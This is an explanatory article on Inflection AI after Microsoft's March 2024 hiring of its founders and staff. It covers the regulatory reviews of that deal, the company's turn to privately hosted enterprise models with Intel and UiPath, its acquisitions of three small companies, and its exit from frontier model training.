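# Inflection AI since March 2024: the company that remained after Microsoft hired its founders

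## What remained in March 2024 and who took over

Inflection AI is an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California, best known for the chatbot Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in March 2022. Suleyman, a co-founder of the research laboratory DeepMind, became chief executive, and Simonyan became chief scientist. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, joined the board. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff, and Inflection continued under new managers with a different business.

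Inflection released Pi, short for "personal intelligence", in May 2023 as a free service. Pi ran on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next and can therefore hold a conversation. Its designers wanted it to be more a companion than a source of information, so it gave short, supportive replies and asked questions back. Inflection trained its own models for Pi instead of paying to use another company's, and it aimed to build frontier models, those among the most capable of their time. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which the company said reached more than 94 per cent of the average performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

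Training at that level is very expensive. In June 2023, Inflection raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and former Google chief Eric Schmidt (Bass, 2024, *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*). VentureBeat put the total raised since the founding at $1.525 billion. Pi had about a million daily users by early 2024, but Suleyman admitted to Bass that the company had not found an effective business model. In the months before the deal, it had been talking to investors about raising more money.

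### What Microsoft got and what it left

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run its consumer AI work, with Simonyan as chief scientist. VentureBeat counted about 70 employees who moved with them. The same day, Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) named Sean White as chief executive and set out a plan to build custom models for businesses. Lawyers now use the term acquihire, or sometimes "reverse acquihire", for a deal in which one company hires another's staff, often with a licence to its technology, without buying the firm.

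The fullest public account of the terms is a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Besides making the job offers, Microsoft obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood in March 2024, so Inflection could go on using the same technology and license it to others. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims over the hiring. Microsoft enlarged its existing line of credit to the company and loosened the conditions on it. It also agreed to lend back some of the departed engineers for a transition period, because the newcomers could not run the systems alone. The CMA adds that Microsoft gained access to computing clusters, but did not base its conclusions on that.

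Inflection kept its models, the Pi service and ownership of its intellectual property. White has said that Microsoft copied the code and received no user information, and the March 2024 statement promised that no third party would get user data without consent. The company also remained a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. But it lost most of the people who knew how to improve the models. The CMA considered this loss central because AI technology becomes outdated so quickly that the rights to it lose value without a team to keep developing it.

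The payment is usually reported as $650 million. The Benton Institute's *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe of Microsoft AI Deal* describes about that sum as part of a licensing fee. The CMA's list gives separate prices for the licence and the waiver and counts the credit line towards the total, but every amount is redacted in the published text. The official record therefore doesn't show whether the $650 million covers both the licence and the waiver, or how it is divided between them.

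The Information reported that Inflection had told its investors they would recover their whole investment and more through the licensing agreement. Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn, as Fortune noted, that all of them would have "a good outcome". But $650 million is well under half of what the company had raised, and Inflection kept some money to operate on. Full repayment must have also drawn on other money, perhaps unspent cash from the 2023 round.

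### "There was no acquisition"

White used those words in March 2025, in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, and stressed that Inflection was an independent company. This is correct with respect to ownership, because Microsoft took no control of the company, which continued to operate under its own board.

The CMA was asking whether two "enterprises" had ceased to be distinct, which is how UK law defines a merger. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, regardless of who owns the legal entity. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets". It said that its new employees had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers, that no minimum number had to accept, and that the licence was there to protect the employees from lawsuits when they used what they knew. It also said that Pi's future still lay with Inflection.

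The CMA rejected this. It compared what Microsoft had obtained with hiring engineers separately on the open market, and concluded that a team with shared projects, priorities and know-how was worth more than its members individually. Such a team could immediately continue its consumer work inside Microsoft. In the CMA's view, the transfer of the core team would have been enough even without the licence.

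The deal also had to meet a test of size for the CMA to have jurisdiction. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which took the combined share of UK visits to chatbot sites above 25 per cent. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had less than 5 per cent. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because it found that removing such a small rival would not substantially lessen competition. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots compared, its share was not growing, and Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned it.

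The European Commission also regarded the agreements as a concentration, its term for a merger, according to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024). It lost its route to a review on 3 September 2024, when the EU's highest court ruled that member states cannot refer a deal to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. Germany's federal competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2024), called the arrangement a de facto takeover. But it declined jurisdiction because Inflection had lacked substantial operations in Germany, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCO Finds That Microsoft’s Hiring of Key Inflection Employees* (2024).

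The American inquiry has had no public outcome. In June 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to gain control of Inflection without a merger review. Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC* said the inquiry could lead to a fine, or to a suspension of the transaction during a full investigation. Microsoft said it was confident it had complied with the law. The relevant law, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, requires companies to notify the government before they acquire assets or shares above a certain value. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) that job offers combined with a non-exclusive licence may fall outside the act, and that regulators suspect some deals take this form for that reason.

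The FTC has not announced a case against the Inflection deal or the end of its inquiry. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine acquihires in general. The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) listed Microsoft's $650 million deal among the examples and noted that regulators had not yet unwound any of them. A month later Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) found little guidance or litigation on the subject. In September 2026 the National Association of Attorneys General published an article on reverse acquihires that opens with Inflection and still reports no American action over it. The FTC is also investigating Microsoft in a separate and much broader matter, which according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) concerns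 cloud software, licensing practices and AI products such as Copilot.

### The new managers

Hoffman stayed and helped recruit all four executives who introduced themselves to the press in May 2024. His position was odd because he was also a Microsoft director when the two companies made their deal.

White came from research and product design. He holds a doctorate in computer science from Columbia University. He had been chief R&D officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, but never its chief executive, according to the Earth Species Project's *Sean White*. Before Mozilla, he founded BrightSky Labs, a creative software company he incubated at Greylock, and led work on new mobile devices at Nokia. Ian McCarthy, the head of product, had been his co-founder and chief operating officer at BrightSky, according to The Org's undated profile *Ian McCarthy*. McCarthy had since worked at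 Verizon Media and Microsoft.

Vibhu Mittal, the chief technology officer, had worked on early forms of generative AI as a graduate student about 35 years earlier and later helped build Google Translate. Ted Shelton became chief operating officer after advising large companies on AI at the consultancy Bain. The group had plenty of experience in user interfaces and selling to corporations, but only Mittal, of the four, had a long record in language technology. This mattered because the company had just lost its chief scientist.

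White is the only one of the four whose post is confirmed by a 2026 source. Inflection AI (2026) quotes him as chief executive in a release of 21 July. The last dated mention of Shelton as chief operating officer and McCarthy as chief product officer is in a February 2025 release, which announced the appointment of Doug Mandell, formerly LinkedIn's first general counsel, as Inflection AI's general counsel. The last dated mention of Mittal in his post is in White's interview with Tech Brew in March 2025. It is unconfirmed whether Shelton, McCarthy and Mittal still hold those posts. Inflection AI described Hoffman as chairman in the February 2025 release, but the July 2026 release lists him as co-founder and does not mention the chair.

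### Twelve people and eighteen months

When VentureBeat visited in May 2024, the company had about 12 employees. Hoffman would not say how much of Microsoft's money was left, saying only that there was "real money" and that Inflection was "well funded for 18 months". White said the company needed engineers, especially for fine-tuning, but did not need investors because Greylock backed it.

Inflection planned to sell what had made Pi unusual to companies that wanted their own chatbots. White's team had in mind customer service agents and assistants that answer questions from a company's employees and managers. It also planned to license the technology to firms that supply chatbots to others. Shelton gave the example of a hotel chain whose system recognises a caller and remembers the last booking. The team reasoned that OpenAI and Google were competing for the mass market and would not bother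 to tailor a personality for each client. Pi would stay online, partly because the company could learn from its conversations. The plan led to a business product, Inflection for Enterprise, in October 2024.

The CMA spoke to potential customers of the old company. None of those who had looked at Inflection's models for business use could name a feature that made them more attractive than established suppliers' offerings. Those conversations concerned an early version of the business idea, before White's team reworked it.

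Hoffman's 18 months ended in November 2025. Inflection was still releasing products in July 2026, though no new funding round has become public. Customers' payments, Microsoft's larger credit line and support from Greylock could all explain how it kept operating, but the company has not said which did. Its size is also unclear, because the figure of 12 predates its purchase of three companies and the CMA redacted what it had learned about the company's position in July 2024.

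### EQ, and how to train it

The team used "EQ", short for "emotional quotient", to describe Pi's special quality, the ability to perceive a user's mood and respond in a way that feels considerate. Hoffman told VentureBeat that he had asked several chatbots how to console a friend whose cat had died. All but Pi gave much the same list, which included flowers and help around the house. Pi replied that Hoffman knew his friend, and asked how the friend would most want him to be present.

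Inflection produced such answers through what it called "empathetic fine-tuning". Engineers first pre-train a language model by feeding it an enormous quantity of text, largely from the web, and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. The model has then absorbed a great deal of information but has no consistent style. Fine-tuning continues the training on selected examples, each of which shifts the weights slightly to make similar replies more likely.

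Inflection fine-tuned on emotional conversations between real people, in which one person responds to another who has confided something deeply personal. Mittal said that the web has no labelled collection of such conversations, that the company had hundreds of thousands of examples, and that the fine-tuning was close to pre-training in scale. For a business client, the engineers would fine-tune again to suit the tone and values of the client's brand.

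A simpler way to give a chatbot a personality is to describe it in a prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. White thought this unreliable because a model with only a prompt to go on "will frequently get confused about which personality it is". Plausibly, this happens because the prompt is a shrinking share of the text as a conversation grows, so it can have less influence on the replies, while the model's weights stay the same. Fine-tuning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a fine-tuned model also reacts to what users type. It is also harder to revise, because changing the weights takes another round of training, while anyone can rewrite a prompt in a minute. White gave VentureBeat no measurements of how much steadier fine-tuning made the personality.

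Mittal estimated that competitors would need at least a year to catch up in EQ. There was little evidence for this even then. Shelton said the field had no accepted benchmark for emotional intelligence and that Inflection would launch an effort to create one. The CMA also found no objective criteria. In the one comparison VentureBeat mentions, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2023 that Pi excelled at "empathetic conversation" against Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. By May 2024 that result applied to the previous year's models, and OpenAI had just improved ChatGPT's memory and released GPT-4o, which put more emotion into its responses.

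When the CMA asked rival developers about Inflection's EQ, almost all had no view, often because they did not know the product. Several said that other chatbots had similar abilities, and one expected EQ to remain a marginal advantage outside uses such as online therapy. Rivals have reasons to play down a competitor's strengths, and their unfamiliarity with the product is not evidence about its quality, though it does suggest that nobody was working hard to close a gap. No independent measurement confirming the lead has come to light since then, although White was still presenting emotional intelligence as the company's distinction at a 2026 conference, according to HumanX's *Sean White*.

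The deal was the strongest reason to doubt Mittal's estimate. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's licence covered all of Inflection's earlier intellectual property relevant to building models and chatbots, and that the transferred team could immediately continue developing EQ. Whatever lead Inflection had in May 2024, Microsoft already held a licence to the technology behind it and employed most of the people who had built it.

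## Inflection for Enterprise: models that customers run themselves

On 7 October 2024, Inflection launched Inflection for Enterprise, the business product that White's team had been planning since the spring. Six weeks earlier, the company was still working out what to offer businesses and was looking at ways for them to run its technology themselves, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). This ability to run the technology themselves became the product's main selling point. Each customer received a language model that Inflection had fine-tuned on the customer's own data and policies. The customer would own the model and could run it on-premises (on its own machines, so that its data never left its network), in the cloud, or in a mix of the two.

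In *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise*, White (2024) listed what the heads of large companies had told him other AI products lacked. They wanted a whole system, not just a chatbot, and one that understood the details of their business. Many could not adopt AI at all because the available products did not fit how they stored their data and so created security risks.

This last problem is worst for regulated firms. A bank or hospital is legally responsible for its records, and an outside AI provider is one more party that could lose them or have to hand them over. *Inflection AI bounces back to serve enterprise AI wish list*, by the analyst firm HFS Research, gives the example of OpenAI's models hosted by Microsoft, which kept customers' data for 30 days, during which a hacker might steal it or a court might demand it. HFS named finance, healthcare, energy and advanced manufacturing as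 Inflection's four target industries.

Inflection's own hosted service could not solve this problem. Customers use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to a model on Inflection's servers and get a reply. Inflection's API terms bar customers from sending any data protected by US health-privacy law, financial-privacy law or the payment card industry's security standard. A hospital that wanted the model to read patient records would therefore need a version it could run privately.

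### What the customer owned

Inflection fine-tuned each customer's model on the customer's own material, such as policies, product information and past documents. It also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model give more of the kind they prefer. In *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise*, Inflection objected that other suppliers had customers upload sensitive data for contract workers around the world to use in training. Inflection would install its tuning system inside the customer's company and let employees give the feedback. An insurer's claims staff, for example, could mark down an answer that misstated the firm's rules, a mistake an outsider might miss. Inflection gave no measurements of how much this improved a model.

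Shelton described three versions in CRN's *Intel Debuts AI Cloud With Gaudi 3 Chips, Inflection AI Partnership*. One ran in the public cloud and one on the customer's premises. The third ran in Intel's cloud, on isolated machines that the customer controlled through its own network. Shelton contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer businesses their models as a managed service. He expected most companies to want a fixed amount of their own computing power for daily use and to need more for short periods of fine-tuning.

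Inflection argued that a company should own its AI, as it owns other things it depends on, so that no supplier can switch it off. But HFS Research's *LLM leader shakes GenAI market with enterprise software licensing* describes the offer as a software licence with support and service guarantees, which is not quite ownership. A fine-tuned model still consists largely of what the original developer built, so the customer can keep using it only with a lasting right to Inflection's part. Because no enterprise contract is public, it is unclear whether that right continues after a customer stops paying.

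### The two models and their price

McKay describes two versions of Inflection 3.0 in *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models*. Pi (3.0) powered the consumer chatbot, with its backstory and emotional intelligence, and suited customer support. Productivity (3.0) followed instructions more exactly and was better at producing JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read.

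Both had a context of 8,000 tokens, the most text the model can handle at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and its own reply. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. In English, 8,000 tokens is roughly 6,000 words, which is enough for most support chats but not for a long contract.

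The API price was $2.50 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $10 per million output tokens (the text it writes). A company that handles a million support chats a month, each with 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, would pay $5,000 a month for two billion input tokens and $3,000 for 300 million output tokens. The table compares this with the cost of the same number of tokens at the prices in OpenAI's *Compare models* as of December 2026.

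| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Context, in tokens | Monthly cost in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection 3.0, either version | $2.50 | $10 | 8,000 | $8,000 |
| OpenAI's model for everyday work | $2 | $10 | 1,050,000 | $7,000 |
| OpenAI's most capable model | $8 | $40 | 1,050,000 | $28,000 |

OpenAI's everyday model is slightly cheaper, about two years newer, and has a context about 130 times as long. OpenAI also cuts the input price to $0.10 for text it has recently processed and stored, which helps a support chatbot that starts every conversation with the same instructions. Inflection does not seem to have cut its price in response. In May 2026, *Inflection 3 Productivity*, a listing on the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, still showed the launch price and the 8,000-token context. A customer choosing the API now would have to like Pi's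 manner enough to accept an older model.

The API is apparently still on sale. Its 2026 documentation offers both 3.0 models, and Inflection AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 11 August, lists the API among the company's business offerings. In the documentation, Inflection AI recommends Pi for customer support but tells developers not to send any personal data, which is awkward because customers asking for help tend to give their names and account details.

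### Why Intel, and what it measured

Inflection had run Pi on Nvidia's chips, but for the new product it chose Gaudi 3, Intel's rival AI chip. Shelton explained the choice at a UiPath conference, in an interview sponsored by Inflection and UiPath, an automation company. SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI and Intel partnership accelerates model deployment for critical enterprise workloads* (2024) reports him saying that companies disliked having to go to the model's provider to use AI. Inflection therefore looked for a chip maker that large companies already trusted, so it could tell them "we'll bring the model to you". He told CRN that the main reason was cost, which matters more when customers have to buy the machines themselves.

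Mittal (2025) wrote in *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* that Inflection also moved to Gaudi because Nvidia's chips were so scarce that buyers were bidding against each other and cloud companies were rationing them. Inflection was struggling to get enough, and Mittal expected customers to have the same trouble. The move took several weeks and required rewriting hundreds of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a particular chip.

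White wrote that running Inflection 3.0 on Intel's hardware gave "up to 2x improved price performance". The published basis for this is a footnote to Intel's announcement. On 9 September 2024, Intel measured the speed of two Gaudi 3 chips and compared it with figures Nvidia had published for two H100 chips. It then estimated the prices, partly from internal analysis. Performance per dollar depends on price as well as speed, so some or all of the doubling could come from Intel's price estimates. The footnote does not name the model Intel ran, so it does not confirm White's statement about Inflection 3.0.

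The test also had little in common with customer service. It used inputs of 128 tokens and outputs of 2,048, while a support chatbot usually reads much more than it writes. A chip's memory speed largely limits how fast a model writes, while reading depends more on how fast the chip calculates. A chip that does well on this test may therefore have less of an advantage in customer service.

### The appliance and the first customer

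The on-premises version was to come as an appliance, a server with Gaudi 3 chips and the model already installed. SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI partners with Intel on new LLM appliance* (2024) gave the first quarter of 2025 as the release date. Inflection had not yet named the manufacturers that would build it.

No public record shows that the appliance shipped. Mittal wrote in March 2025 that Inflection had delivered models to its first customers in the cloud and on-premises, but he did not mention an appliance, and the company could have installed its software on servers that customers already had. When IBM began offering Gaudi 3 in its cloud later that year, Intel called this the chip's first major commercial deployment, so Inflection can't have sold many appliances before then. In June 2026 Inflection AI's *Human-centric, velocity-driven, enterprise AI* still advertised a "purpose-built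 server", without a shipping date or a customer's name. By then the product page no longer listed the version in Intel's cloud, which Inflection AI's *Introducing your enterprise AI dream team* had still offered in November 2025.

Intel's difficulties may explain part of this. Fortune's *Intel’s AI dreams slip further out of reach* (2025) reported in January that Gaudi was selling badly and that Intel had cancelled the chip meant to succeed it. Companies expect to use a server for years and then replace it with something compatible, so the cancellation made a Gaudi appliance harder to sell.

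Both companies had also said they expected Intel to be an early customer. Later in October 2024, Intel's chief information officer, Motti Finkelstein, said only that his staff were testing possible uses. In its annual IT report, Intel (2025) describes an AI platform it built itself, which has 30,000 monthly users, and says it is still "investigating" Gaudi for generative AI. The report does not mention Inflection. Intel may have used the product on a small scale, but there is no evidence that it became a significant customer.

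### Who was paying

The best evidence of demand comes from White, who told Tech Brew in March 2025 that hundreds of people were paying to use the API. He also said a wealth-management company, which he could not name, was using a private version because its data could not leave its network. Its staff used the system to help decide what to say and do, so they valued a model that could hold a conversation as well as retrieve facts. Other companies were trying it for internal support and for searching their own data.

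White gave no revenue figures, and he said the API users were "just starting to experiment", so many of them probably spent very little. The wealth-management company is better evidence for the product because it needed both privacy and EQ, but it is only one case and has not been independently confirmed. In August 2025, Inflection AI's homepage still referred to "pioneering early customers" without naming any.

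### Is it cheaper to run AI in-house?

Inflection also argued that owning AI would save money. Inflection AI's *New Report Reveals Benefits of AI Sovereignty for Enterprises* summarises a study the company produced with the analyst firm GAI Insights. The study compared the cost of running models in-house with the cost of using GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud and Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, on Amazon's. For a large call centre, the in-house option saved $200,000 in the first year and nearly $1.2 million in the third. For bankers using AI, it saved about $500,000 in the first year and up to $2.3 million by the third.

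Inflection sold on-premises AI, so it had a direct interest in the result. Its summary leaves out the assumptions that would determine that result, such as how many tokens each business used, what the servers and the staff to run them cost, and how much of the time the servers were busy. Idle time matters a great deal because a company pays for its own server even when it isn't using it, while a cloud customer pays only for use. HFS warned Inflection's prospective customers about paying for idle servers and about high upfront costs.

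The study's largest number is its estimate that a call centre with 45,000 workers would save $30 million a year if AI made them 1 per cent more productive. A cloud model could produce the same saving. If the two call-centre estimates describe businesses of similar size, the figure even weakens the case for in-house AI. The third-year saving of $1.2 million from running the model in-house equals a productivity gain of only 0.04 per cent, so a slightly better cloud model would be worth the extra cost.

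### Why not use an open model?

A company could get most of this control without Inflection. Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download these open-weight models, fine-tune them and run them privately, and no supplier can switch them off afterwards. Llama 3.1 405B was already available when Inflection launched its product. Running it in-house would have been the closest comparison, but the GAI Insights summary gives no separate cost for that. Companies without servers can run open models on private machines in the cloud. For those that want their own hardware, Intel has announced that Dell sells a Gaudi 3 system with open-source software, which is close to what the appliance would have been.

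Inflection replied that most companies could not do this well. It said in its launch release that training large open models takes a lot of time, money and technical skill, and Shelton said in Intel's announcement that businesses "don't have the expertise to fine-tune a model themselves". That's a fair point about many companies, and HFS agreed that some of those building their own systems would end up with worse models. But HFS also thought Inflection's product suited only companies that had already run AI projects at scale and had access to deep technical expertise. Those are the companies best able to manage an open model without help.

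HFS also warned that customers who bought the whole package could be stuck with it while competitors released better models. Inflection replied that most businesses would accept a slight delay and that it could follow new advances quickly. Two years later, Inflection's documentation still presents the 3.0 models as its flagships. The only newer model it lists, a test version called Pi (3.1-Preview), is a fine-tuned version of Llama.

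## Three acquisitions and the decision to leave the frontier race

In the seven weeks after launching Inflection for Enterprise, Inflection bought three small companies. It acquired Boundaryless, a consultancy based in Switzerland, on 22 October 2024. On 26 November it added BoostKPI, which made software for analysing business data, and Jelled.ai, which made an email assistant. Inflection disclosed no prices. On the day it announced the November purchases, White told TechCrunch that Inflection would not compete with the companies building the largest AI systems. He wanted to build what SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI acquires automation startups BoostKPI and Jelled.ai* (2024) calls an "enterprise layer", which would help companies use AI in their operations.

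### Boundaryless

Boundaryless specialised in robotic process automation (RPA), software that carries out rule-based steps in office systems, such as copying an invoice into a ledger. Its founder and chief executive, Erik Gillet, had earlier run RPA projects at the lens maker Essilor, according to The Org's *Erik Gillet*. The firm's staff had installed UiPath's RPA software at Fortune 500 companies. In *Inflection AI Expands Agentic Capabilities with Boundaryless Acquisition*, McKay thought this experience was probably what attracted Inflection.

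A language model can do little inside a large company until someone connects it to the company's systems, and Inflection had few people to do that. Inflection said the Swiss headquarters would become its first European office, and the team there would sell and install the product and help partner firms do the same across Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Little public evidence shows what came of this. Neither White nor Mittal mentioned Boundaryless when they discussed the company's purchases in March 2025, but both were talking about technology and Boundaryless mainly brought consultants, so the omission may mean little. UiPath Marketplace's *Boundaryless Group* still lists the firm under its own name and web address, but the profile is undated and may be old. No client has publicly said that the team installed Inflection's product.

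### Agentic Workflows

On the day it announced the Boundaryless purchase, Inflection introduced Agentic Workflows, which it had built with UiPath. An AI agent is a system that takes actions for its user as well as answering questions. In *Bringing Agentic Workflows into Inflection for Enterprise*, McCarthy (2024) argued that businesses needed agents more than another chatbot. He proposed "AQ", or action quotient, as a companion to IQ and EQ, but did not suggest a way to measure it.

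An employee made a request to the system in ordinary language, and Inflection's model interpreted it and triggered an automation, a series of steps that a developer had set up in advance. UiPath's software then carried out those steps in the employer's accounting, sales or personnel systems. UiPath had more than 1,400 ready-made connections to such systems, so Inflection didn't have to build its own.

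As White explained the reasoning to Tech Brew, a language model is probabilistic, so it can respond differently to the same request and is sometimes wrong, while UiPath's software is deterministic and always follows the same steps for the same input.

### Does this solve hallucination?

In its November release, Inflection AI said that Agentic Workflows "solves the challenges of AI hallucination", the tendency of language models to produce false statements that look correct. A month earlier, McCarthy had written more cautiously that some risk of hallucination remains in any model, although he too presented the hybrid design as the answer.

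If the model can only choose from a list of approved automations, it can't invent a new procedure or skip a step. But it still chooses the automation and may supply details such as a name, a date or an amount. If those details are wrong, the software will still carry out the procedure with them.

Suppose the model reads 10,000 invoices and gets the amount wrong on 2 per cent of them. UiPath's software then enters 200 wrong figures in the ledger. A rule check, such as comparing each amount with the original purchase order, could catch 90 per cent of these and leave 20. If the check also stops 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct invoices, employees have to look at 278 invoices, made up of 180 real errors and 98 false alarms.

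Reviewing 278 invoices is much less work than reviewing 10,000, so such a system could be well worth buying. But most of the protection comes from the check and the employees, and a company could add both to any supplier's model. The 20 remaining errors would also be hard to find because they look plausible enough to pass the check. Inflection published no error rates for Agentic Workflows, so "reduces" would have been a safer word than "solves".

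### What came of the UiPath partnership

In its own announcement, UiPath said it would bring Inflection's model into Autopilot, its AI assistant, and support the version of the model that customers ran privately. It saw Inflection as an option for its many customers in regulated industries. Inflection also planned to offer UiPath's software in Intel's cloud.

The partnership's only public result is a small add-on that connects UiPath's software to Inflection's. Inflection AI's *Inflection.Pi Connector* (2024) came out on 17 December 2024, and its marketplace page shows fewer than 100 downloads and no later version. The number of users could be higher, because a large company needs to download a connector only once and private customers may have had their own arrangements. Still, this is a weak result for a partnership aimed at UiPath's whole customer base.

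UiPath has meanwhile made OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the default model in GenAI Activities, the components that let an automation use a language model (UiPath, *Integration Service release notes*, 2026).

### BoostKPI and Jelled.ai

BoostKPI's main product was Ada, a chatbot that let people analyse data without writing code. A marketing manager could upload advertising results and ask which campaigns were most cost-efficient. Ada replied in words or with a heatmap, a coloured grid that makes patterns easier to see, and could send an alert when it found something unusual. Amit Manjhi, the co-founder and chief executive, had worked at Google and the shopping company Wish.

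Jelled.ai's assistant sorted and summarised incoming email, filtered out promotions and drafted replies in the user's style. Jelled's co-founder and chief executive, Ruslan Belkin, had led engineering teams at LinkedIn, Twitter and Salesforce. Inflection planned to add Ada to its enterprise product and use Jelled's technology to spot trends in a company's email and Slack messages, such as a run of complaints about the same product.

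The two purchases complemented each other. Ada worked on structured data, such as tables, while Jelled worked on the messages in which employees explain what is happening. A model with access to both could be used to detect a fall in sales and find the email that gave the reason. Employees' correspondence is among the most sensitive data a company holds, so Inflection's offer to run everything on the customer's own machines suited this use.

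White said in March 2025 that BoostKPI had sped up Inflection's work on data analysis, and Jelled its work on email and other office systems. Mittal wrote that both acquisitions had brought strong founding teams, and that with more people Inflection had resumed training models. Neither White nor Mittal gave an example of a customer using Ada or the email assistant inside Inflection for Enterprise.

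The acquired companies' people are easier to trace than their products. Belkin was Inflection's head of platform engineering in November 2025 (The Engineering Leadership Podcast, *Specs as the new source of truth*, 2025). VentureBeat put Inflection's headcount at about 12 in May 2024, and *Inflection's CEO talks about rebuilding a startup* (Hays, 2024) reported about 70 by December. It's unclear how many of the newcomers came with the three companies. But Inflection had lost about 70 people to Microsoft in March, and buying small companies was a quick way to replace experienced engineers.

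### From "100x" to "a distraction"

The founders had wanted to build ever larger models. In *Inflection-2*, Inflection AI invited engineers to join "as we scale 100x from here". It had 22,000 Nvidia H100s, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) used to train AI. In the company's *Redefining the Future of AI*, White, who had recently taken over, still ranked its model among the five most competent in the world.

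By 26 November 2024 his position had changed. He told TechCrunch that he would not compete with companies building systems of 100,000 GPUs, and that existing models were good enough for most businesses. He also doubted the business value of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Two weeks later he gave Hays a different reason to look beyond the largest models. He said developers had probably used up the free data on the internet but had barely touched the data that companies and individuals keep private. On this view, a company would gain more from a model that could use the company's own records than from one with a little more general knowledge.

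In March 2025 White told Tech Brew that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was "a distraction for us". He preferred to build tools that helped people and organisations do more. He said Inflection was still training models with more parameters (weights) than its earlier ones, but was staying out of the race to build systems of 500,000 or a million GPUs.

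### The models that Mittal announced

On 6 March 2025, Mittal said Inflection was in the final stages of testing a new family of models, from small ones that could run offline on a phone to large ones that needed a cluster of machines. They used a design called mixture of experts, which divides part of a model into many smaller networks, or "experts". For each token, the model uses only a few experts, so it can store a great deal of information with fewer calculations than a conventional model of the same size.

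Mittal said the largest model had a top-tier score on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description of an everyday event. This was weak evidence of quality, because OpenAI had reported about 95 per cent for GPT-4 two years earlier, leaving little room for a newer model to stand out. HellaSwag also does not test whether a model can follow a company's rules or hold a considerate conversation, which is what Inflection was selling.

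He promised more details within weeks, but there is no sign that Inflection released the family to customers. Its public catalogue still consists of the 3.0 models and the Llama-based test version. The company may have used the new models internally, since Inflection AI's *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence* describes research on distillation, which trains smaller models to imitate larger ones, using "our proprietary foundation models", but it doesn't identify those models.

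One possible explanation is that good open-weight models made the family unnecessary. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong and inexpensive one in January 2025, and Belkin later discussed DeepSeek's work on the podcast as an example of research that can force a company to change strategy. The show notes do not say that Inflection changed its own strategy in response, but building its next test model on Llama would be consistent with that.

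### Why Inflection could not stay in the race

The decision not to spend on frontier training was sound regardless of White's opinion of what businesses needed. SiliconANGLE put the cost of the GPUs for a leading model in the billions of dollars. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion in total and had told its investors they would get their money back. GPUs were already its largest expense, Mittal wrote, and job applicants wanted to know how many it had before accepting an offer. White told Hays he had "plenty of runway" and was not raising money, which was realistic only if the company stayed out of the race.

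Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* used the example of Inflection's 22,000 chips to question scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Inflection's history is weak evidence against them, because its last model under the founders came close to GPT-4 by the company's own measure, but the company lacked a way to make money from it.

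Newcomers could still enter the field if they had enough money. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025 and released a model called Inkling in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inflection no longer had the founding team that might have raised that much. Character.AI, another chatbot company whose founders had left, also quit the frontier race. Its new chief executive said it had given up the founders' aim of building AGI, Futurism reported.

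### Did better models matter to businesses?

White's forecast has held up less well than his decision. S&P Global (2025) noted in April that GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on some science, coding and mathematics tasks. Many businesses write software, so the difference in coding alone was a reason for them to care.

His doubts were more reasonable for customer support, Inflection's main market. Developers usually charge for the text a model writes while reasoning, even if the user never sees it. At Inflection's price of $10 per million output tokens, a million replies of 300 tokens each cost $3,000. If the model wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the bill would rise to $33,000, and customers would wait longer for an answer.

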